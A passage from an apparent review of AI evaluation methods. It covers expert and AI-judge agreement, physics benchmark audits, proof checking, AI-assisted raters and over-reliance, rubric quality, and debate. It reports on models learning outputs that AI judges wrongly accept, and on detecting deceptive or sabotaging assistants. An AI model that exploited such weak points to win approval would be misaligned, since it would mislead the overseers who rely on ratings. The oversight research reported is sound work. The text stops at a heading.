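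OpenAI also trained an AI judge to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other 71% of the time. Both figures give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, which raises the agreement expected by chance. If graders preferred the professional in 50% of cases and the model in 30%, and called a tie in the other 20%, chance agreement would be 54%. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be about 0.37 for the experts and 0.26 for the AI judge, a proportionally larger gap than the one between 71% and 66%.

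The judge, built on GPT-5, agreed with the experts less when it graded OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own outputs. The experts also agreed with each other most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. Both kinds of agreement therefore fall as models improve.

An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a similar level of agreement on professional advice. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers in their own fields. They agreed with AI judges that are now outdated on the better answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with 50% for guessing.

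### What experts see that automatic grading misses

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on European business decisions. Its 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on in finance, marketing, product and general business. A question might involve a German personnel decision that requires the company to consult its works council. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do.

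Two experts graded every answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as reasoning and local knowledge, worked through the checklist, and ranked all the answers to the question. An answer "solved" the question if its scores averaged at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. For 33 questions, the person who had written the question also wrote an answer, which other experts graded in the same way. Arnal and colleagues then had an AI judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, regrade the models' answers.

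| Answers written by | Questions solved | Rubric score from experts | Rubric score from AI judge | Checklist met, by experts | Checklist met, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (33 questions) | 92.4% | 4.33 | not reported | 94.9% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
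| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The AI judge put the six models in the same order as the experts did, and its rankings agreed with individual experts' rankings more than the experts' rankings agreed with one another. But it exaggerated the differences between models, scoring the best and worst 1.82 rubric points apart when the experts scored them 1.10 apart. Someone could have used the judge to choose the best of these models, but using it to decide whether that model was good enough to advise a company would have meant overestimating the model's reasoning and presentation. Arnal and colleagues tried only one AI judge, so another might have done better.

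The gap between models and experts is probably smaller than the table suggests. Authors revised each question or its checklist, taking about 30 attempts on average, until a weaker Claude model met no more than 60% of the checklist, as graded by another AI model. This process selected for points that models tend to leave out. The people who wrote the expert answers had also written the checklists, so they knew which points would earn credit.

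The difference was much smaller on the rubric, which the experts could not tailor to their own answers. The experts' answers averaged 4.33, and Fable 5 averaged 4.15 on almost the same questions. Yet graders ranked the expert's answer above all six models' answers 74% of the time, compared with 14% expected by chance. They seem to have seen something in the experts' answers that the rubric scores barely reflected, even though they had the checklist in front of them when they ranked.

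Research is even harder to grade automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A program can confirm that an experiment ran, but only someone who understands the problem can judge whether it answers the question. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and researchers may be harsh judges of other attempts at their own question.

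METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has found fast progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which models fail half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but this progress is harder to quantify because there is no answer key and evaluators have to decide what counts as good work.

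### When experts and other readers prefer different texts

Experts can differ from other raters in what they prefer, not just in how accurately they judge. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how expert and lay readers judged short passages in the style of 50 award-winning authors, written by AI models and by writers with graduate training in fiction. In blind comparisons, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages to those from models that had only received a prompt. Lay readers had no such clear preference.

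When the researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, experts preferred the AI passages, and lay readers' preferences also shifted toward them. The experts' original verdict therefore depended on how the model was used.

Preferences about novels are a matter of taste, so a publisher who wants to sell to the general public should ask ordinary readers to rate them. In medicine, experts' judgments matter more.

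A rubric may not capture why raters prefer one text to another, even when the raters are specialists. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each summarised the research on a clinical question. Three AI systems that searched the medical literature also wrote summaries for the same questions. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for five questions they had not written about, without knowing who wrote what.

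The specialists preferred their colleague's summary in 26 of 50 evaluations, about twice what chance would give. But rubric scores barely differed between the human summaries and those of the best model, Anthropic's Sonnet. Correctness averaged 9.14 out of 10 for the human summaries and 9.12 for Sonnet's, and conciseness was tied at 9.52. The human summaries scored higher on usefulness, 8.14 to 7.34, but the difference just missed statistical significance. In their comments, the specialists mentioned qualities the rubric didn't cover, such as clinical judgement and the way a summary combined several sources.

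These specialists also correctly identified the human summary 64% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Some may have preferred it partly because they recognised a colleague's style. The models in the study were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a version of Sonnet, all well behind current ones, so the result is better evidence of how specialists judge than of what models can now do.

### When the experts' questions and answers are wrong

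Grading against an answer key still relies on the judgment of whoever wrote the key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study, checked six physics benchmarks. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol on four of them and collected the 250 questions on which every attempt was marked wrong. Physics PhD students then decided whether the fault lay with the model, the question and its reference answer, or the grading program.

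They blamed the model in only 12 cases, or 5%. In 143 cases, the question or its reference answer was defective, and in the other 95 the program had rejected a correct answer. On one problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the program gave the model no credit. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving a distance or any other way to work it out.

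Experts wrote the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of advanced academic knowledge. The auditors found 86 of its 202 text-only physics questions (43%) defective. The true share may be higher, because they looked only at questions the model had failed. One reference answer had the right formula but an error in the final arithmetic.

The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy before and after the audit.

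| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Questions kept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | Failed questions | 116 of 202 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | Failed questions | 87 of 100 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | Failed questions | 74 of 100 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | Failed questions | 82 of 100 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All questions | 49 of 50 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
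| CritPt | 56 of 70 questions | 54 of 70 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

The score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because Ansari and colleagues dropped 86 of the 202 questions. The number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 to about 91. Dropping the questions was reasonable, since nobody can fairly mark an answer to a broken question, but it means the two percentages come from different tests.

The auditors also chose which questions to check based on where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Of the 116 questions they kept, it had answered 104 acceptably at least once in an earlier run. Nobody checked whether those 104 were sound, so if the model had matched a wrong reference answer on some of them, it would have kept the credit. This selection should favour GPT-5.6 Sol over other models, but Claude Fable 5 improved almost as much, from 47.0% to 75.7%. Most of the dropped questions were therefore probably flawed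 regardless of which model was tested.

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the marking was at fault. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on PRISM-Physics rose from the equivalent of 13 correct answers to 70, even though the test was shorter.

CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and similar materials, gives the fairest comparison. Specialists checked every question, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The same AI judge marked the answers before and after these changes, and the score rose by 26 points. A repair could make a question easier by stating an assumption the model previously had to guess, though Ansari and colleagues say they did not simplify the physics.

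For CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the auditors worked out their own answers without access to the official ones. Before they repaired any questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 they examined. If it had failed all the other 14, it would still have scored 66% overall, about twice the published 32.3%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the marking. However, the auditors could use AI tools to work out their answers. They were responsible for checking the results, but they would have missed any error they shared with the tools.

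The auditors sometimes disagreed too. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failed questions on the other four benchmarks and gave the same verdict on 71%. In most of the disagreements, both reviewers agreed that the model was not at fault and differed only on whether the question or the marking was. In 22 cases, they disagreed about whether the model was at fault, which is more than the 12 model errors in the final count. Even if all 22 were model errors, the total would be at most 34 out of 250. The reviewers also saw an AI-written assessment of each case before deciding, which could have led both to make the same mistake.

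Expert review was still the only way to find these problems, and it also explained some of the model's real mistakes. On one question, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the three values 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the values. A developer who saw only a score of zero would not know that the model had the physics right and had misread the question.

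### What remains to check when a computer has checked the proof

In mathematics, evaluators can avoid unreliable answer keys by using a language such as Lean. Someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a program confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so a reviewer does not need to search hundreds of pages for an invalid step. But the program checks only the theorem as written, and a person still has to decide whether that theorem matches what mathematicians meant.

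Small details can change the meaning. When Lean subtracts non-negative whole numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in code. A theorem can also be true only because it applies to nothing. If it begins "for every object with properties A and B" and no object has both, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no object could be a counterexample.

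One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions and has a property called a mass gap. The theory must be "non-trivial", partly because physicists already know how to construct theories of particles that never interact. If the definition in a formal statement of the problem included one of those theories, the existence theorem could be far easier to prove, but proving it wouldn't solve the problem. An expert would have to notice this from the definition, since the proof could be flawless.

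In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the existence half of the Yang-Mills existence and mass gap problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted it the next month in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. Proof checkers don't test for this, because missing credit doesn't make a proof invalid. Readers who know the earlier papers can recognise a borrowed construction even if the notation has changed.

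Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof, because the statement and its definitions are shorter. Experts can also test the statement by asking whether known examples satisfy the definitions, or whether the theorem implies something they know to be false. If two groups write the statement separately, the program can check a proof that the two versions are equivalent. These checks can still miss a misunderstanding that both groups share. The CritPt audit found a question whose answer varied by a factor of four because its author had left a standard convention unstated, and other specialists in the field could have read the question either way.

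### The cost and supply of qualified raters

The 1,980 comparisons for one model would cost about $170,000 at GDPval's average of $86 for a first review. The real cost may be lower, because experts can rank several pieces of work at once and should get faster when they see a task again. But it may be higher, because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the $86 from the median wage in each occupation, and experts with 14 years' experience usually earn more than the median.

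In EuroExec, an expert took about five hours to grade all six models' answers to one question. With two experts for each of the 413 questions, this comes to about 4,130 hours. Arnal and colleagues later found that 150 questions would have been enough to establish the same ranking, which would have cut the work to about 1,500 hours. Smaller studies of this kind are a sensible way to rank models whose scores are far apart, as these were, but they would not separate two models with nearly equal scores.

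Evaluators cannot always find enough qualified people, even when they can pay them. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks for GDPval. Ansari and colleagues left 14 CritPt problems unaudited because they lacked people with the right expertise, and could find only one reviewer for 54 of the 250 failed questions. The ten headache specialists had to judge one another's work as well as write their own. Arnal and colleagues warn that they will lose access to their experts over time, so adding newer models to EuroExec may mean repeating the whole study with different people.

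Longer tasks will make this worse. METR estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold in a year. If that continued for a year, tasks at the limit of what public models can do would go from requiring 27 hours of skilled work to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. An evaluator who wanted one person's attempt for comparison would have to pay for all those hours.

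Expert time also limits how much a company gains from a good model. In GDPval, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt is not good enough. Ignoring the few minutes the model itself takes, the average time per task is

109 + (1 − w) × 404

where w is the share of attempts that pass. If w is below about 27%, the professional would be quicker working alone. At 39%, which was GPT-5's win rate, the work goes about 1.1 times as fast, and at 85% it goes 2.4 times as fast.

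The formula assumes that the professional always recognises a bad attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of rare catastrophic mistakes, where a missed error would matter most. Even if the model never failed, the professional would still spend 109 minutes on each review, so the work could go at most 3.7 times as fast unless reviewing became quicker.

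## Does AI assistance make raters more accurate?

An AI assistant could shorten expert review by pointing out likely errors before the expert starts, and it might catch some that the expert would miss. But the assistant will sometimes be wrong, and a rater who can't check a model's output may not be able to check the assistant's claims either.

### Forms of assistance

Forms of assistance differ mainly in how much of the judgement they leave to the rater. A critique lists possible faults in an output. Retrieved evidence is a set of passages from web pages or documents relevant to a claim. A suggested verdict is the assistant's judgement of whether the output is correct, often with reasoning and a confidence score. An assistant can also write the rubric that a rater applies, or split a question into subtasks and leave the rater only the ones where its confidence is low. In routing, an AI judge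 decides most items and passes the uncertain ones to people.

Researchers first tried helping raters with AI-written critiques. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to be misleading. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors who worked with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

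Those results were encouraging, but even when assistance makes raters more accurate, a developer may still have no reason to use them. If an AI judge is right 90% of the time and its help raises raters' accuracy from 70% to 85%, the judge would still do better alone. The harder goal is complementarity, where people and AI together judge more accurately than either could alone. One obstacle is over-reliance, where a rater follows the assistant into an error they would not have made alone.

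People working with AI don't often outperform both the AI alone and people alone. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 review of 106 experiments found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It typically did better than both when people were stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, as will increasingly be the case for raters of advanced models.

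### Sending people only the uncertain items

Even raters who are less accurate overall can help if they are better on some identifiable part of the work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

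The AI judge was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers had fine-tuned for fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 30 of 33 usable runs, its confidence was 91%.

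The judge was right on 87.7% of sentences. The 475 crowd workers, who could search the web but had no assistant, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 62% or less, the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the judge only 60.5%. When Jain and colleagues used the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the judge's on the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

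The gain from routing over the AI judge alone is

s × (h − a)

where s is the share of items that go to people, and h and a are the accuracy of people and of the AI on those items. Here, s is 14.6% and h − a is 10.8 points, so the gain is 1.6 points. The workers' accuracy on the other sentences makes no difference, because nobody uses their verdicts there.

Under this formula, overall accuracy would have reached only about 93.5% even if people had been right on all 280 sentences sent to them. This is because the judge made roughly 125 of its 236 errors on sentences where it was fairly confident, and routing never sends those to a person.

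Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the measured gain is probably a little larger than it would be on new sentences. But they found gains across a range of thresholds, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### Evidence without a verdict

In a second wave, Jain and colleagues tested whether an assistant could help people with the sentences that were hard for the AI judge. The assistant was the same AI, so on these sentences it was less accurate than the people it was helping. Ten groups, averaging 72 crowd workers each, saw different parts of its output or none. The instructions warned workers who had assistance that the assistance could be misleading. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups.

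| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.)

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning did best when the AI was right and much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so the display made little difference to overall accuracy. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without reasoning also caused significant over-reliance.

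Raters who saw only search results and quotations selected as evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. A program checked that the quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Search results alone had almost no effect, which suggests that selecting the quotations mattered.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help overall. Of the nine kinds of assistance, only quotations significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and that result would no longer be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons. Showing verdicts with reasoning lowered accuracy, and that drop was significant at the 0.001 level.

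Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its verdicts and reasoning were still significantly less accurate than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

### What happened when the raters improved

To combine routing with assistance, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw search results and evidence. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, significantly higher than the 89.3% from routing to unassisted raters in the first wave.

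However, people who had taken part in earlier experiments could join this one, so practice may explain part of the gain. A later wave supports that explanation, as individual unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the hard sentences, showing raters evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the fullest display, which included verdicts, reasoning and confidence, reduced it from 74.1% to 70.0%.

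| Who judged the hard sentences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge | 87.7% |
| Unassisted raters, first wave | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, some with earlier practice | 91.3% |
| Unassisted raters, later wave | 90.3% |
| Raters with evidence, later wave | 90.5% |
| Raters with the fullest display, later wave | 88.9% |

Practised raters without help therefore achieved about half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The comparison is rough because the later wave had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes a majority vote less accurate. The size of the practice effect is also less certain for majority votes than for individuals, because the first wave's majority accuracy is 80.6% in the main text but 84.7% in an appendix. The later wave's majority accuracy was 85.8%.

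Routing beat the AI judge in every row of the table, so complementarity held when the raters changed, even though assistance no longer helped. A developer who tests an assistant with beginners and then gives it to experienced raters may find that it doesn't help them, or that it makes them less accurate.

### Routing on a wider range of tasks

Fact-checking suits routing because the judge's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on a more varied set of 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving the user. Rishub Jain led this project too, so it is not an independent replication.

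The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model, and 420 crowd workers answered the same questions. Xu and colleagues dropped one source of questions on which the AI was almost always right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952.

The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the workers' majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the AI alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a true effect that small, so it can't show whether routing helped.

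One reason was that people could correct few of the AI's errors. They were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to just under 78%. If human and AI errors had been independent, the 8.9% would have been about 15.5% (the AI's 31.1% error rate times people's 49.9% accuracy). People and the AI tended to fail on the same questions, probably because some questions are hard for both.

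The other reason was that the AI's confidence didn't identify the items where people were more accurate. On the three sets of deceptive conversations, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Recalibrating the confidence scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

That failure is unfortunate because people and the AI noticed different things in two of those sets. In one, people caught an assistant steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links that looked like educational material. In the other, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI found sabotage hidden in routine work, such as payments of the wrong amount. Assigning cases of social manipulation to people and technical threats to the AI might work better than routing by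 confidence, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance on the items where the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. In the first, workers saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

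Most of the improvement came from items the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items the AI had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change. Workers adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when its answer was right and 61% when it was wrong. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

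Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking study. When the AI's answer was wrong, workers who saw its suggestions were no less accurate than workers who didn't. Some may have followed a bad suggestion into an error while others found the right answer listed second, but we can't tell from the averages how many did each. The comparison group was also not strictly unassisted, since its workers could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

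In the other kind of assistance, the AI split each question into an average of about nine subtasks. It answered those it was confident about, asked a person about the rest, and combined the answers. This method had a majority-vote accuracy of 29.5%, lower than either people or the AI achieved alone.

The results varied greatly by task, but each task had very few items. On questions that required web searches, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On questions about long texts, it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the AI alone also scored 62.5%, and people received only 0.5% of the subtasks. On the 17 deceptive conversations, accuracy was zero. The AI had created subtasks about the subject of each conversation, such as advice about gardening, and none of them addressed the actual question of whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

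### When raters already know the AI's answer

In practice, raters usually see the output they are evaluating and know that the model is generally good. Recchia and colleagues tested whether this knowledge leads to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They chose questions that most people can't answer from memory, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers.

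In the first experiment, 192 crowd workers each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three of the four. The workers were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. If they had adopted all of the model's initial answers, they would have scored 75%.

When the model's initial answer was wrong, which happened 192 times, the workers reached the right answer only 72 times, or 38%. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model itself switched to the correct answer. In 40, the worker got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. A model that made consistent mistakes would give raters fewer such clues.

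Half of the workers also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Their final accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the others' 69%. They did significantly better than the others when the model was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the web. The 106 participants were British freelancers, each paid at least $840 to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4 and researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

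Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people with no AI help also averaged 73%. On average, online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. Someone who checked nine correct facts in an answer would then feel that they had verified it, even if its conclusion was wrong.

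Scores varied less among people who saw GPT-4's answer without the list (a standard deviation of 4 points) than among the ten people without AI (12 points), which suggests that GPT-4's answers strongly influenced people. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the same answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the best. Ten people are too few to establish this, and they were not randomly assigned to work without AI.

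Samuel Bowman and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in an influential 2022 study, in which people who consulted a language model were more accurate than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will become less useful as models improve.

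Both experiments used models that are now long outdated, and asked only questions with two options. But newer models give people even more reason to expect a correct answer, so confirmation bias could easily be stronger now.

### Who writes the rubric?

A rubric can guide a rater without revealing the AI's verdict on an output. But whoever writes the rubric decides what counts as good work, and an omission can mislead as much as a wrong verdict. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics written by experts with those written by models. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, for example because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks for each request without seeing the answers.

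Two people then judged a random sample of 100 pairs with each kind of rubric, and so did a Gemini model:

| Judge | Accuracy with expert-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Guessing would give 50%. Both judges lost about 30 points when they switched to Gemini's rubrics, so rubric quality mattered much more than which judge applied the rubric. Generating more rubrics per request or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap for AI judges.

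Model-written rubrics tended to cover a request's explicit requirements but miss the implied ones. For example, one user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The expert's rubric checked whether the answer asked for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, which favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%, so a careful rater who followed that rubric would have chosen the worse answer.

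The test had only two human judges and didn't measure how well they did without a rubric. It therefore shows that model-written rubrics were much worse than expert ones, but not that they were worse than using no rubric. Zhang and colleagues also selected pairs with misleading surface features, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary outputs.

### Can AI-assisted raters certify AI feedback?

Raters can test AI feedback as a training method by comparing a model trained on it with one trained on human feedback. If an AI assistant helps them compare, the test itself depends partly on AI feedback. A similar problem arises if raters use a rubric that the developer also used to reward the model. In both cases, the human verdicts are independent only to the extent that raters notice what the assistant or rubric missed.

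The risk depends on how often the assistant misses the judged model's errors. If m is the share of wrong outputs that the assistant misses, the raters' false approval rate is

m × f₁ + (1 − m) × f₀

where f₁ is the chance that they accept a wrong output when the assistant approves it, and f₀ is the chance when the assistant objects.

Suppose raters working alone accept 40% of wrong outputs. With an assistant, they accept 80% of the wrong outputs it approves and 15% of those it objects to. If the assistant approves 20% of wrong outputs, raters accept 28% of all wrong outputs, so the assistant helps. If it approves more than about 38%, raters would do better without it.

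Training on AI feedback can increase m, because the model learns to produce outputs that AI judges accept. In the next table, both models are right 80% of the time, and raters accept 90% of correct outputs with or without assistance.

| Model | Errors the assistant misses | False approval rate with assistance | Approval rate without assistance | Approval rate with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
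| Trained on human feedback | 20% | 28% | 80% | 78% |
| Trained on AI feedback | 70% | 61% | 80% | 84% |

Unassisted raters would correctly find no difference between the models. Assisted raters would put the model trained on AI feedback six points ahead, because its errors are the ones their assistant misses.

There is little direct evidence on how often an assistant shares the errors of the model it checks. In the fact-checking study, the assistant and the answers both came from Gemini models. The assistant could search the web, which should have helped it find mistakes that a model relying on memory would repeat. But Jain and colleagues did not test it on another company's answers, so the study can't show whether it missed Gemini's errors more often than those of other companies' models.

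In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the advice on how to check them. For every wrong answer, experts thought that at least one of GPT-4's suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Participants who had the suggestions were still no better at finding the mistakes. The useful suggestions may have been hard to pick out, because experts considered only about 40% of the suggestions helpful.

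Indirect evidence suggests that choosing an assistant from another company reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In Zhou's study, the self-trained model's wrong answers became more convincing to judges from other model families too. In Mao's astronomy study, leading models from different companies agreed with each other much more than with human raters.

Giving raters evidence instead of verdicts should weaken the circularity, because a quotation from a reliable source doesn't depend on the assistant's judgment. However, the assistant still chooses which quotations raters see. If it makes the same mistake as the model, it may search for supporting evidence and never find the page that contradicts the answer. To catch this, raters would need time to run their own searches, but the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues had that time and still grew more confident in wrong answers.

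A developer could have some raters work without the assistant and compare the results. If the model trained on AI feedback leads by more with assistance than without it, shared errors may be the cause, but the assistant may also have helped raters notice real faults in the other model. To tell these explanations apart, the developer needs reference labels from people who have not seen the assistant's output, or from a source such as a proof checker. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as models improve. The developer could also plant known errors in both models' outputs and measure how many the assistant misses, although planted errors may be easier to find than the ones a model learns to make.

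## Can debates and planted errors show how far to trust a rating?

Debate and planted errors are two adversarial ways to deal with raters who can't fully check an output. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them, which is meant to improve the rating. A developer plants errors to measure how often raters accept wrong outputs, and can then correct for those mistakes.

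### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models that know more than their supervisors. A rater who can't find the flaw in a model's argument may still recognise it when an equally capable opponent points it out. A model trained to win debates should learn to avoid claims that its opponent can refute. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than exposing a lie and that the rater can follow the refutation.

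Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, staged debates about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one answer to a rater who had not read it. The rater first said how likely each answer seemed, and the debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The debaters and rater then took turns. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software. After each round, the rater gave new probabilities and decided whether to continue.

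The rater's score was

log₂(q) − 0.05n

where q is the probability that the rater finally gave to the correct answer, and n is the number of times the rater continued the debate. Without the penalty for length, a rater who stays at 50% scores −1. One who puts 90% on the right answer scores −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.3, so it pays to be honest about uncertainty. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to that debater's answer.

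Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. They make that answer wrong half of the time, without telling the rater when. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice as many characters per turn as each debater, so that raters saw similar amounts of text in both formats. They describe consultancy as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where a model defends its answer and nobody contradicts it.

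### The first experiments with human raters

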